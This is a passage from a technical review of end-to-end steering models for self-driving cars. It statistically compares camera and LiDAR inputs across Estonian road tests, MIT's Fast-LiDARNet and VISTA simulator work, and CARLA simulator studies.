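| LiDAR 1 | 8.44 km | 2 | 4,221 m | 0.22 m |
| LiDAR 2 | 8.47 km | 2 | 4,233 m | 0.24 m |
| LiDAR 3 | 8.43 km | 3 | 2,811 m | 0.25 m |

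The camera-based models needed a total of 13 interventions in 25.2 kilometres, and the LiDAR-only models needed 7 in 25.3 kilometres. In a blog post about the study, Tampuu notes this difference but does not claim that the LiDAR-only models are better.

That caution is justified. The paper has no significance test for this difference, but the counts are enough to run one. If both sensors had the same underlying intervention rate, each of the 20 interventions would be about equally likely to fall in a camera drive or a LiDAR drive, like 20 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 13 to 7 is

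p = 2 × Σₖ₌₁₃²⁰ C(20, k) / 2²⁰ = 2 × 137,980 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.26.

A difference this large would therefore appear about a quarter of the time even if the two sensors were equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the camera-based models' intervention rate runs from 0.7 to 5.5 times that of the LiDAR-only models.

Even this test slightly overstates the evidence for a difference, because it treats all the interventions as independent, when some models may be worse than others. If each model counts as one observation, 8 of the 20 ways to divide the six models into two groups of three give a difference at least as large as the observed one, so p = 0.4. With three models per sensor, this second test cannot give a p-value below 0.1.

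The results are sensitive to a single run. The team drove the second LiDAR-only model again the next day, and it needed no interventions. Including that run would lower the coin-toss p-value to about 0.07, but including it would be unfair because no camera-based model had a second run.

All six models stayed within about 25 centimetres of the human driver's path on average, so this offset gives no reason to prefer either sensor.

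More driving could settle the matter fairly easily. If the true rates were the ones measured here, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 85 interventions, or a little over 100 kilometres per sensor. That is about 13 runs of the track instead of three. Balesni and colleagues report about 20 minutes per run, so each sensor would need four to five hours of driving, ideally spread over more than three models.

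### Different seasons and different faults

The team meant to test both sensors in the same conditions, but every session had a problem with one sensor or the other. In November and February, a missing software setting swapped red and blue in the images given to the camera-based models. By the time the team repeated the camera tests in May, the LiDAR had moved from the centre of the roof to the front.

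| Session | Camera-based models | LiDAR-only models |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021, autumn | 665–744 m per intervention, red and blue swapped | 2,811–4,233 m per intervention |
| February 2022, snow | Left the road at once, red and blue swapped | 226–425 m per intervention |
| May 2022, early spring | 1,199–4,232 m per intervention | 252–481 m per intervention, LiDAR moved |

In both sessions without snow, the faulty sensor did far worse, so neither session is a fair comparison. The comparison of 13 interventions with 7 therefore uses the LiDAR results from November and the camera results from May. Tampuu and colleagues warn against comparing the values directly.

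The team considers both days close to ideal for the sensor tested. The November day, when the LiDAR-only models were tested, was dim and cloudy with a little light rain. The May day, when the camera-based models were tested, was mostly cloudy with short spells of sun. But the season probably favoured the LiDAR-only models. In November the vegetation looked much as it had in late October, when the team made its last training recordings. The earliest training recordings date from 20 May, so the camera-based models were tested in early spring without any training data from that time of year.

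The validation set, which decides when training stops, included the test track, although the network never trained on recordings of it. Based on the lengths the paper lists, about 48 of the 80 validation kilometres came from that track. This may have made all six models slightly better on this road than on an unfamiliar one. It should matter much less for the comparison between sensors, because the camera and LiDAR models had the same validation drives.

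The journal's four reviewers asked about typos, tables and the length of the introduction, but not about the six months between the tests or the swapped colours. One of them described the LiDAR input as a combination of LiDAR and camera imagery. The LiDAR models received no camera data, but the mistake is easy to make because the LiDAR images look like photographs.

### Later camera-based models near Elva

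Later tests suggest that camera-based models can do as well on this kind of road as the LiDAR-only models did. In September 2022, Balesni and colleagues compared six kinds of camera-based steering model, all trained on the Tartu recordings. The one closest to the original camera-based models, with the same basic network and training target, needed 2, 2 and 1 interventions on three runs, each covering a 4.3-kilometre section near Elva in both directions. The total was 5 interventions in about 26 kilometres, compared with 7 in 25 for the LiDAR-only models.

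Selection makes the later result look better, since the researchers first used about twenty test runs to choose the best model of each kind and then discarded the worst of that model's four final runs. They made no such selection for the original LiDAR-only models. Even so, the original 13 interventions are weak evidence that the camera lacked information needed to follow the road.

The same tests show how much results can vary by chance from one run to the next. A model that chose among 512 possible steering angles needed 1, 7 and 1 interventions on its three runs. Balesni and colleagues list strong sun, raindrops on the camera and differences between safety drivers as reasons for discarding a run, and any of these could also have affected the earlier study.

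The University of Tartu also used the recordings for a student contest in June 2023. Five camera-based finalists drove 9 kilometres near Elva, and according to the Autonomous Driving Lab's *Rally Estonia Challenge 2023 Results*, they needed between one and four interventions each. Because the best teams were so close together, the organisers concluded that road following was too simple a task. A real difference between cameras and LiDAR will also be hard to detect if good models of both kinds need only a few interventions per run. Neither of these later projects repeated the LiDAR comparison.

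### Training on the test track

To test how much of the difficulty came from the road being new, the team trained one more model for each sensor, adding a recording of the test track in each direction to the training data. The LiDAR-only model drove 8.4 kilometres without an intervention. The camera-based model needed three interventions, about the same as the models trained without those recordings.

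Tampuu and colleagues conclude that the LiDAR-only model clearly benefited from the added recordings, and that 500 kilometres of driving is not enough for good generalisation to similar roads. The second claim may well be true, but the evidence for the first is weak. One of the ordinary LiDAR-only models also completed the track without an intervention on its second day, with no training data from that track. The timing was also unequal, because the added recordings date from 26 October, a month before the LiDAR test and half a year before the camera test.

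With the added recordings, the average open-loop steering error fell from about 6 degrees to 4 for LiDAR, but only from between 6.3 and 6.7 degrees to 6 for the camera. This is not a fair comparison, because the team tested the LiDAR-only model on the same October recordings it had trained on and the camera-based model on new recordings from May. A lower error on training data would be expected with any sensor.

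In an earlier experiment with the same car and type of LiDAR, a model trained on additional roads drove better even on a familiar one. *Using LiDAR as Camera for End-to-End Driving* (van Gent, 2021) compared a LiDAR-only model trained on a single track with another trained on that track plus several others. On the shared track, the first model needed 6 interventions in about 10 kilometres and the second needed 1. The second model also had about 1.4 times as much training data, so the variety of roads may not fully explain the difference.

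### Night

The LiDAR-only models could drive in the dark without any night-time training, although probably not as well as by day. In two night tests, the second LiDAR-only model needed 8 interventions on the first run (one every 1,027 metres) and 3 on the second (one every 2,792 metres). The model trained with test-track recordings needed only 1 intervention in 8.5 kilometres.

Tampuu and colleagues call the drop in performance minimal, which seems to understate the drop for the second model. It needed 2 interventions in two daytime runs and 11 in two night runs of almost the same total length. The coin-toss test gives p ≈ 0.02 for that difference. One possible cause is the ambient infrared channel, which goes dark at night. Every model in the night tests received this channel, and a model trained on depth and intensity alone might do better.

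The camera-based models steered off the road immediately. Their images had swapped colours as well as being dark, but the team expected correct colours to make little difference. The daytime results support this, since the same models drove at least 665 metres per intervention with swapped colours. The swap alone therefore can't explain the immediate failure, though it may have made the effect of darkness worse.

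The camera-based network that failed was small and had trained only on daylight images, so its failure doesn't show that cameras are useless at night. In Mallak and Maalouf's simulator tests, the camera-based model with pretrained image features completed most of its night runs after only daytime training. A fairer road test would include a pretrained network of this kind and another camera-based model trained partly on night drives.

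### Snow

Snow was a much bigger problem than darkness for the LiDAR-only models. The three models needed 19, 22 and 34 interventions, or one every 425, 364 and 226 metres. Together they needed 75 interventions in 23.8 kilometres, about eleven times the November rate. The camera-based models, again with red and blue swapped, left the road immediately.

The LiDAR-only models had most of their trouble where the road ran between open fields. On the team's map of one winter drive, only one intervention is in the forest, and the car also handled a stretch with roadside bushes. Tampuu suggests that snow reflects the laser so differently from gravel and plants that the models had to rely on depth, which is more informative among trees than in a flat field.

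That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a model given only depth struggled even in the forest when there was no snow. In the team's intensity images, the vegetation, unlike the road surface, looked similar from season to season, even after the leaves had fallen. Trees and bushes may therefore have given the models familiar intensity patterns as well as useful distances.

Snow also makes a road slippery, so some of the interventions may have happened because the car responded differently to the same steering command. This would be a problem whichever sensor the network used.

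### Intensity, depth and ambient infrared separately

To find out which LiDAR measurements mattered, the team trained models on single channels and tested them in November alongside a model that used all three channels.

| Input | Distance | Interventions | Distance per intervention | Time over 1 m from the human's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three channels | 8.49 km | 0 | More than 8,492 m | 2.0% |
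| Intensity | 8.45 km | 2 | 4,223 m | 7.0% |
| Depth | 1.68 km, stopped early | 22 | 76 m | 20.0% |
| Ambient infrared | 0.33 km, stopped early | 19 | 17 m | 17.5% |

The intensity-only model needed about as few interventions as the three-channel LiDAR-only models had the day before, but it was less precise, spending 7% of the time more than a metre from the human's path. With one model and one run per input, only the large gaps in the table are reliable.

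Distance measurements alone were nearly useless on this road, even though people usually value LiDAR for measuring distance. A LiDAR intensity image resembles a black-and-white infrared photograph taken with a flash, so the LiDAR-only models' advantage at night probably came mostly from the sensor's own light. An infrared camera with a strong enough lamp might provide some of the same benefit, but nobody in the Tartu project tried one.

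Depth is likely to matter more in traffic, where a car has to keep its distance from others. These drives did not test that, because the safety driver took over for oncoming cars. Tampuu and colleagues suggest using LiDAR images as a fallback or alongside a camera, and do not expect them to replace camera images as the main input for driving.

Depth alone can sometimes be enough. In the earlier thesis, van Gent's depth-only model drove about 10 kilometres with no interventions, while the intensity-only model needed one and the model with only ambient infrared needed four. But the depth-only model swerved uncomfortably, which van Gent thought was because it could detect little except the road's edges and so oscillated between them.

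That test was easier because the track had supplied about two thirds of the training data and the car drove at a constant 30 km/h. Van Gent's training data also included artificially rotated views and recordings of a human correcting the car after a model had steered it badly, neither of which Tampuu and colleagues used. Depth alone may therefore be enough to stay on a familiar road at low speed if the model is trained to recover from errors, but it was not enough on an unfamiliar road with plain cloning.

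Van Gent also noticed that the intensity-only model and the model with all three channels failed at the same place, where tyre tracks led off the road. Such tracks are easy to see in the intensity image but could easily be missed in the depth image, and the models had apparently learned to follow them. This usually helps on gravel, which has no lane markings, but marks on the ground can mislead a LiDAR-only model just as they can a camera-based one.

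### Smooth steering as a predictor

During the tests, the steering wheel usually began to shake before an intervention. The team thought the shaking might be a sign of uncertainty in the model, since its output differed between almost identical images. If so, engineers could run models on recorded drives and reject those with jerky output before putting them in a car.

They measured jerkiness with a quantity called whiteness:

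W = √[(1/D) Σᵢ (δPᵢ/δt)²]

Here δPᵢ is the change in the predicted steering angle from one frame to the next, δt is the time between frames and D is the number of frames. A prediction that changes by 1 degree every tenth of a second has a whiteness of 10 degrees per second. Lower values mean smoother steering.

Across 17 test drives, open-loop whiteness had a correlation of −0.72 with distance per intervention. The correlation for average steering error was similar, at −0.76. Combining the two gave −0.82, but that improvement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). Tampuu and colleagues point out that smoothness can't be the only criterion, because a model that never turned the wheel would have a perfect score.

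Eight of the 17 drives had swapped colours or a moved LiDAR. Across the other nine, the correlation between whiteness and driving was still about −0.75, so those faults alone do not explain the link. However, nine drives are too few to show that whiteness can rank good models reliably. The first two LiDAR-only models both drove about 4.2 kilometres per intervention, even though their whiteness was 52 and 30 degrees per second.

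This measure is also a poor way to compare sensors. The LiDAR recorded 10 frames per second and the camera 30, so a random jump of the same size between frames counts three times as much for the camera.

Other tests in Tartu were less encouraging. Van Gent found that no open-loop measure, including whiteness, predicted how well the models drove. Balesni and colleagues tried to improve one type of model by smoothing its output. Of their two attempts, the one that smoothed it more cut the whiteness of the model's commands from 166 to 57 degrees per second, but raised the average number of interventions from 2.3 to 4.7 per run. Jerky steering may be a sign of a bad model, but smoothing it did not make this one drive better.

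Closed-loop simulation seems more promising. Balesni and colleagues also ran their models in VISTA, a simulator that builds new views from real recordings. Across 17 models, the number of simulated crashes had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the number of real interventions. They chose the recording that agreed best with the road tests, so the true correlation is probably somewhat lower. VISTA can also simulate LiDAR, so researchers could test both original kinds of model under matching conditions, without the six-month gap.

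### A moved LiDAR, swapped colours and a one-pixel shift

When the LiDAR was accidentally mounted at the front of the roof instead of the centre, the four LiDAR-only models drove only 252 to 604 metres per intervention. For the three models not trained on the test track, this was about a ninth to an eleventh of their November distance, a drop about as large as the one caused by snow.

The season is unlikely to be the main reason, because the training data included drives from late May and the LiDAR-only models had handled far greater changes at night. The team tried to compensate by cropping the LiDAR image differently. Cropping can correct the direction of view but not the changed pattern of distances.

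Swapping red and blue also made the camera-based models worse, but by a smaller amount. The three main models drove 1.7 to 6.4 times as far per intervention with correct colours in May as with swapped colours in November, though the change of season may explain part of the difference. A person could still easily understand the swapped images, especially on a dull autumn day, but the networks evidently depended on the exact colours.

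Most worryingly, shifting the section of the image that the network received by only one pixel to the left or right noticeably changed the car's position on the road and made certain turns harder. One pixel covers about a third of a degree. If the section starts slightly too far to the left, the road appears too far to the right, and the model steers right to follow it. The error repeats in every frame, so it steadily biases the steering. A slightly twisted camera bracket could have the same effect.

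Training on varied views might reduce this sensitivity. A LiDAR image covers the full circle around the car, so van Gent could slide the 90-degree window sideways to imitate a car pointing in the wrong direction, then add the matching correction to the steering angle. Tampuu and colleagues avoided artificial views, partly because networks sometimes learn to recognise the distortions in them instead of learning to drive. That concern applies mainly to warped camera images. Sliding the window across a LiDAR image does not warp it, so the method seems well worth testing against the one-pixel problem.

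*Comparing Output Modalities in End-to-End Driving* (Aidla, 2022) describes a related approach for cameras. The model predicts waypoints instead of a steering angle, and the software expresses the human driver's path relative to the camera that took each image. One model can then learn from all the car's cameras, each with a different view of the road. Aidla expected such a model to tolerate small changes in camera position and found preliminary tests promising, but left a full evaluation to later work.

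## Test cars at MIT: a LiDAR-only driver and a three-sensor comparison

The Estonian team turned LiDAR data into images so that one image network could process data from both sensors. A group at MIT kept the data as a point cloud and designed a network for it. In 2021 the group published two studies that used full-size cars. Liu and colleagues built Fast-LiDARNet, a network that steers from LiDAR points. Amini and colleagues then compared it with a camera-based model and a model for a third type of sensor, on the road and in their simulator, VISTA 2.0.

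In the simulator, the camera-based model almost never crashed, while the LiDAR-only model crashed in 15% to 43% of its runs. Their results were much closer on the road. Part of the gap in the simulator probably comes from how VISTA 2.0 simulates LiDAR.

### Fast-LiDARNet

Liu and colleagues put a 64-beam Velodyne LiDAR on a Toyota Prius and recorded 32 kilometres of suburban driving. They used 29 kilometres for training, about a sixteenth of the training distance in Estonia, and 3 for testing. They did not train a camera-based model, so their results show how well a LiDAR-only model can drive, but not whether a camera-based model would have done better.

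Fast-LiDARNet divides space into 20-centimetre voxels and uses sparse convolution, which skips empty voxels. It has four blocks of layers, and a convolution after each block halves the resolution, so the voxels grow from 20 centimetres to 3.2 metres. Fully connected layers then turn the features into steering. One version receives only LiDAR data and follows the lane, while another also receives a rough street map with the route marked on it.

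Much of the engineering was aimed at making the network faster. The researchers moved the search for neighbouring voxels onto the graphics processor and gathered scattered data into one regular block before each multiplication, which made sparse convolution 3.6 times faster. A smaller network design gave a further 2.6-fold speedup. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and vehicles, the network processes 11 scans per second, just enough to keep up with a LiDAR that produces 10 per second.

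### Predicting steering ahead of time

Fast-LiDARNet predicts the steering for the car's present position (x₀) and for points 1 metre ahead (x₁), 2 metres ahead (x₂), and so on. If a model predicts only the current steering, a single bad scan can produce a bad command. Predicting the later steering requires no extra labelling, because the recording already contains the human's steering at those points.

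After travelling a distance *d*, the car therefore has several predictions for the same spot: x₀ from the present scan, x₁ from the scan 1 metre back, and x₂ from the scan 2 metres back. The software matches them up using the car's measured movement. A plain average steadies the steering, but a failed scan also produces bad predictions for the next few metres, and a plain average lets them affect the steering at each of those points.

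### Evidential fusion

Evidential fusion weights each prediction by the inverse of its estimated variance:

x̂ = Σᵢ (xᵢ/Vᵢ) / Σᵢ (1/Vᵢ)

Here xᵢ is one of the predictions for the current spot and Vᵢ is its variance. The variance comes from a method that Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Deep Evidential Regression*. The network outputs four numbers for each prediction:

- γ, its best estimate
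- ν, the number of imaginary observations that support this estimate
- α, which plays a similar role for the estimate of the noise
- β, which grows with the spread of those observations

The variance is then V = β/(ν(α − 1)). It should measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of similar training data rather than from noise in the data. Training fits the network to the human's steering and penalizes high ν and α wherever the prediction is wrong. Estimating the uncertainty takes only one pass through the network. The usual alternatives run several networks, or one network several times, which is hard to do ten times a second in a car.

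Suppose the car is in a bend with a radius of 50 metres, so the correct curvature is 0.020 per metre, and the LiDAR has just failed. Let α = 3 and β = 0.000008 for every prediction.

| Prediction for this spot | Curvature per metre | ν | Variance | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 m back | 0.018 | 2 | 0.000002 | 33.1% |
| From 1 m back | 0.020 | 4 | 0.000001 | 66.2% |
| From the failed scan | −0.030 | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 0.7% |

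The weighted average is 0.0190, close to the right value. The plain average is 0.0027, so the car would go almost straight on, and a model that used only the present scan would turn the wrong way. (The algorithm as printed in the paper also divides the weighted sum by the number of predictions. That is presumably a misprint, since it would shrink every steering command.)

This works only if the network assigns a high variance to the bad prediction. If the failed scan's prediction had a variance of 0.000001, the fused curvature would be −0.0004, worse than the plain average. Fusion can also compensate only for short LiDAR failures. Once the car has driven farther during the failure than the network predicts ahead, every available prediction comes from a failed scan.

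### How reliable the variance is

Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, found that for a given α, the fit to the data depends on β and ν only through β(1 + ν)/ν, so the fit alone cannot determine the variance. With α = 3, for example, ν = 4 and β = 8 fit exactly as well as ν = 1 and β = 5, because both give 10, but the first pair means a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 2.5. The training penalty does not determine the right values either, because its only effect on ν is to lower it wherever there is an error.

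In experiments by Meinert and colleagues, ν mostly reflected how quickly the network had learned each part of the data. Large errors early in training left it low. The variance was still high where the network had no training data, which explains why the method often works. But they call the method a heuristic and consider only relative changes in its uncertainty conclusive. They list Fast-LiDARNet among the safety-critical applications that adopted the method after only simple demonstrations.

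Fusion tolerates some error in such a heuristic, because doubling every variance leaves the weights unchanged. The ratios between variances still have to be roughly right, and later evidence on that is mixed. In *probly*'s tests (2026), evidential image classifiers were among the worst methods at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones. In *Ev-YOLO* (2026), by contrast, an evidential object detector trained on one set of driving images became better at flagging its own errors on two other sets. Neither result concerns steering from LiDAR. A complete LiDAR failure is also easy to detect, since counting the returning points would reveal it, so handling such failures well is weak evidence that the variance would also rise in an unfamiliar street.

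### Road tests of Fast-LiDARNet

Liu and colleagues drove each version of the lane-following model round a test track twice, at fixed speeds. They then repeated the drives while triggering a LiDAR failure every 50 metres. Evidential fusion did best in both conditions. Plain averaging beat the single-scan models when the LiDAR worked but amplified the errors when the LiDAR failed. They show the interventions as marks on a map and give no totals. With only two runs per version in each condition, small differences are not informative.

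The researchers also started the car at a bad angle to the road and counted the trial as a success if the car was driving stably again within 10 seconds.

| Model | Share of successful recoveries |
|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.06 |
| Fast-LiDARNet, present scan only | 0.86 |
| Fast-LiDARNet, plain average | 0.89 |
| Fast-LiDARNet, evidential fusion | 0.89 |

PointNet is an older network that processes points separately and combines them only at the end. It needs 12 times as much arithmetic as Fast-LiDARNet, and it also crashed almost at once on the ordinary test track. The other three results are within each other's margins of error, so evidential fusion made no clear difference to recovery. Using a network that can combine neighbouring points mattered far more, as did training on rotated scans with steering corrected to bring the car back to the centre line within 20 metres. Without the rotated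 scans in training, the car crashed frequently.

With the street map added, the model could also turn at intersections. It had more trouble with small side streets than with large ones, and slightly more with left turns than with right turns, perhaps because a car turning right can follow the nearby road edge. When the researchers removed the route from the map, the model alternated between left and right as it entered the intersection, then made a wide, unstable turn. MIT CSAIL's article about the project, *More efficient lidar sensing for self-driving cars*, lists bad weather and interaction with other vehicles as future work.

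### Were the test roads new?

Liu and colleagues do not say whether the 29 kilometres used for training included the test track. The track may well have been excluded, because the same laboratory had taken care to do this a year earlier. In *Learning Robust Control Policies for End-to-End Autonomous Driving From Data-Driven Simulation* (2020), Amini, Gilitschenski and colleagues tested the same model of Prius on a track of just over 3 kilometres and confirmed that none of their real training data came from the area. Without a similar statement for Fast-LiDARNet, its results cannot count as evidence about unfamiliar roads.

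The 2020 study is better evidence on that point, although only for cameras. Its model learned by trial and error in the first version of VISTA, with a reward for staying in its lane and no human steering labels. It then drove more than 10 kilometres at 20 km/h without an intervention on a rural track where lanes and road edges were unclear, plants grew onto the road and trees cast strong shadows. Of two models trained on steering labels from CARLA, a simulator with artificial scenery, one needed an intervention every 220 metres and the other every 700 metres.

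No interventions in 10 kilometres is a good result, but it does not prove that the model would go very much further. With 95% confidence, the true figure is at least 3.3 kilometres per intervention, and the better models in Estonia drove about 4.2. (The Estonian cars were also faster and on a different kind of road.)

### How VISTA 2.0 creates recovery training

Collecting views from a car that is leaving its lane is dangerous on a real road, so VISTA 2.0 makes them from ordinary recordings:

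1. It places a virtual car near a recorded drive, off the centre of the lane and pointing in a slightly wrong direction.
2. It finds the nearest recorded frame, rebuilds the scene in three dimensions and works out what the sensor would record from the virtual car's position.
3. A conventional controller, which receives the car's exact position, computes the steering that would bring it back.
4. The simulator stores the view with this steering as its label, moves the car and repeats the process.

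The driving model then learns to reproduce the controller's steering from the sensor data alone. The controller uses pure pursuit, which steers along an arc to a point on the desired path. If the point is a distance *L* away and *y* to the side, the arc has a curvature of 2y/L². For a point 10 metres away and 1 metre to the side, the curvature is 0.02 per metre, which is a radius of 50 metres.

To create a camera view, the first version of VISTA estimates the distance of every pixel with a neural network, moves the pixels to their new positions and fills the gaps from neighbouring pixels. The recorded image covers 120 degrees and the model receives a narrower one, so this version can rotate the view by up to 15 degrees. It can also shift the view by up to 1.5 metres. For LiDAR, VISTA 2.0 recasts the beams from the new position and fills the gaps with a small network. That network learned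 from simple interpolation between measured points rather than from denser real scans, so it could not learn what the LiDAR would have measured in the gaps.

The third sensor was an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures. Those changes depend on the car's own movement, so a cloned model can detect how the car is already turning and repeat it. By day, such a model had a lower open-loop error than the cloned camera-based model (0.18 against 0.64), but it never recovered from a bad starting position on the road. Amini and colleagues solved much of this problem by making the virtual car take a random step before each recorded view, so that the model could no longer infer the correct steering from the car's movement. Road interventions fell from 28 for the cloned model to 18 with simulator training and 6.5 with the random steps added.

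Recovery training of this kind has since spread to much larger camera-based models. In *SimScale*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) altered the paths of recorded drives, rendered the new views and added corrective driving, which made three types of planner more robust. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes a driver-assistance system for real cars that uses a model trained on shifted views and on views from a learned video simulator.

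Feng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RAP*, argue that synthetic views need not look realistic, because driving depends more on geometry and movement than on texture and lighting. They replaced photographic rendering with simple drawings of the objects in the scene and still got leading results on several benchmarks. If they are right, a wrong distance in a synthetic LiDAR scan could do much more harm than a smudged texture in a synthetic photograph, which should do little.

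### Crashes in the simulator

The simulator-trained models differed enormously in how often they crashed, meaning that they strayed more than 2 metres from the human's path:

| Condition | Camera | LiDAR | Event camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.002 | 0.334 | 0.166 |
| Night | 0.000 | 0.330 | 0.200 |
| Sun | 0.002 | 0.322 | 0.084 |
| Rain | 0.006 | 0.426 | 0.051 |
| Urban | 0.004 | 0.316 | 0.324 |
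| Rural | 0.000 | 0.150 | 0.442 |

Almost all of these rates are multiples of 0.002, which suggests about 500 runs per condition. If so, the camera-based model crashed once by day and never at night, and the LiDAR-only model crashed 167 times by day and 165 times at night.

The LiDAR-only model drove very consistently between day and night, but badly in both, averaging about 26 centimetres from the lane centre. We would expect this if darkness hardly changes the laser measurements and something else limits the model. The camera-based model was just as consistent and also drove well, averaging 10 centimetres from the lane centre by day and 7 at night.

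Rain had a larger effect on LiDAR. The crash rate was a third higher than in sunshine, a difference too large to attribute to chance if the 500 runs were independent. They may not have been, since they all came from only a few hours of recordings. The rainy recordings could also come from harder roads.

The simulated crash rates are hard to compare with the Estonian results because Amini and colleagues do not give the length of a run. Without it, a crash rate of 0.33 cannot be converted into a distance per intervention.

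### The road trials

The road trials covered 45 kilometres in a Lexus. They took place in Devens, Massachusetts, according to *Researchers release open-source photorealistic simulator for autonomous driving* (Gordon, 2022). Each model drove the outer loop of a test track three times. There were at least six models, two for each sensor, so each drove at most 7.5 kilometres on average. As with Fast-LiDARNet, the researchers do not state whether the training data included the track's roads.

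With both the camera and LiDAR, the simulator-trained models drove much better than the cloned ones. The event-camera model needed far more interventions than either. For the camera and LiDAR, Amini and colleagues again mark the interventions on a map without giving totals, so the recovery test offers the clearest comparison between them:

| Training | Camera | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 0.27 ± 0.13 | 0.16 ± 0.11 |
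| Simulator training | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 0.83 ± 0.22 |

The camera is ahead in both rows, but the gap is well within the spread of the results. The gap was far larger in the simulator, where the LiDAR-only model crashed more than 100 times as often by day. The 0.83 is close to the 0.89 that Fast-LiDARNet reached with only rotated scans, so elaborate new viewpoints may add less for LiDAR than the comparison with plain cloning suggests. The tests were not identical, though, because the later one also moved the car up to 2 metres sideways.

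### Why the camera did better than in Estonia

The biggest difference between the MIT and Estonian night tests is that the MIT models had already trained on night driving. Their three hours of recordings included day and night, sun and rain, and urban and rural roads. VISTA 2.0 therefore provides no evidence on how a camera-based model drives at night without having trained on night recordings. The Estonian camera-based models had trained only on daylight drives and failed at once in the dark. The two results are compatible because a small camera-based network can learn to drive at night but needs night examples to do so. In the 2020 study, camera-based models also learned to drive from night recordings, though more slowly than from day ones.

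In daylight, LiDAR's lead in Estonia and the camera's small lead in the MIT recovery test could both easily be due to chance. The gap in the simulator needs more explanation, because chance cannot account for it.

One possible cause is the difference in networks. Tampuu and colleagues used the same design for both sensors, whereas at MIT the camera had a simple five-layer image network and LiDAR had Fast-LiDARNet. The 20-centimetre voxels may also be too coarse for this task, because a painted lane line is usually 10 to 15 centimetres wide and so shares its voxels with bare asphalt. In Estonia the LiDAR-only models depended mainly on intensity, the channel in which such markings appear. If Fast-LiDARNet used intensity poorly, the MIT result shows a weakness of that network rather than of LiDAR.

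The synthetic LiDAR scans are a more likely cause. Gordon explains that the simulator has to generate a new cloud of millions of points from sparse views. It also has to move the LiDAR data further, because the camera recorded 30 frames per second and the LiDAR only 10. At 72 km/h, camera frames are 67 centimetres apart and LiDAR scans 2 metres apart, so even a virtual car in the middle of its lane can be a metre from the nearest scan.

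The models' errors on real recordings support this explanation. By day, the cloned LiDAR-only model's open-loop error was 1.4 times that of the cloned camera-based model, but it crashed eight times as often in the simulator. The mismatch was greater for the simulator-trained models. On real recordings in sunshine, the LiDAR-only model had the lower error (8.3 against 22.4), yet it crashed in 32.2% of simulated runs, compared with 0.2% for the camera-based model. Open-loop error is a poor guide to driving, so this is only weak evidence. But the simulator-trained LiDAR model was trained on synthetic scans, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain its crashes. Either the scans had lost details that it needed, or the network was too weak to use them.

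Finally, three hours of data is very little, a fifth of what the Estonian team had. If LiDAR needs less data because its images look similar by day and night, a small dataset should have favoured it. But a small dataset also contains few roads, and the recordings supplied both the training data and the simulated tests. Amini and colleagues do not say whether or how they kept the two separate. A camera-based model could have learned to steer partly by familiar buildings and trees, which would help in the simulator but not in another town. The Estonian models could not have learned the test track's landmarks this way, because their training drives did not include it.

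## The CARLA simulator: unseen towns and routes with and without LiDAR

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator with artificial towns, adjustable weather and simulated traffic. Researchers can withhold a whole town from training and then send models with and without LiDAR along the same routes, which would be very expensive on real roads.

Adding LiDAR to cameras improved driving in most of these tests, but often by less than a better network, pretraining or better training data did. Very few studies tested matched models in a town absent from training. In one 2020 study that did, LiDAR helped far more in the new town than in the old one.

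### Towns, secret routes and scores

Some CARLA tests withhold a town or certain kinds of weather from training. For the official leaderboard, researchers submit a model, and a server runs it on 100 secret routes. A secret route can still be in a town the model was trained on. Chitta and colleagues trained their fusion model, TransFuser, on all eight public towns and could describe the leaderboard's road layouts only as potentially unseen.

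One leaderboard evaluation takes over 100 hours, so they also created Longest6, a set of 36 routes that researchers can run on their own computers. The routes average 1.5 kilometres, with as much traffic as the simulator allows. All six Longest6 towns were in TransFuser's training data.

Both tests use the same scores:

- **Route completion (R)** is the percentage of the route that the car covers, with a deduction for driving outside the lanes.
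- **Infraction score (P)** starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a penalty: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object and 0.70 for running a red light.
- **Driving score (DS)** is the average of their product over all N routes: DS = (1/N) Σᵢ RᵢPᵢ.

A car that covers 80% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light has an infraction score of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and a driving score of 80 × 0.42 = 33.6.

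Driving further can lower the score because each infraction multiplies it by a factor below 1. Suppose a car hits another vehicle once in every tenth of a long route, and each collision multiplies the score by 0.6. The car scores 20 × 0.6² = 7.2 if it stops after two tenths of the route, but only 100 × 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6 if it finishes.

### Early fusion studies

*Multimodal End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and colleagues, 2019) gave a driving model colour images and depth, and compared combining the two early, midway and late in the network. According to Chitta and colleagues, adding depth brought significant gains. The depth data covered every pixel, while LiDAR measures sparser points, so the result is stronger evidence that distance information helps in general than that LiDAR does.

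*Conditional Imitation Learning Driving Considering Camera and LiDAR Fusion*, a 2020 workshop paper by Eraqi, Moustafa and Honer, compared a camera-based model with a camera-LiDAR fusion model in a new town. Both models learned from the same automatically recorded drives and received commands such as "turn left". The fusion model also received a small LiDAR image, 90 by 32 pixels, that stored only distance. Each column covered 2 degrees, or about 70 centimetres at a distance of 20 metres.

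They used the original CARLA benchmark, which has one town for training and another for testing. A run succeeds if the car reaches its destination before a generous deadline. The table gives the success rates in two kinds of weather that were absent from training. Each rate is based on 50 runs.

| Task | Training town, camera | Training town, camera and LiDAR | New town, camera | New town, camera and LiDAR |
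|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One turn | 98% | 100% | 72% | 92% |
| Several turns | 88% | 92% | 34% | 68% |
| Several turns in traffic | 82% | 86% | 30% | 64% |

Adding LiDAR raised the success rate by at most 4 percentage points in the training town, but by 20 to 34 points on routes with turns in the new town. The largest gap, 34 successes in 50 runs with LiDAR against 17 in 50 without it, would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.001), although retraining either network might have produced a different score.

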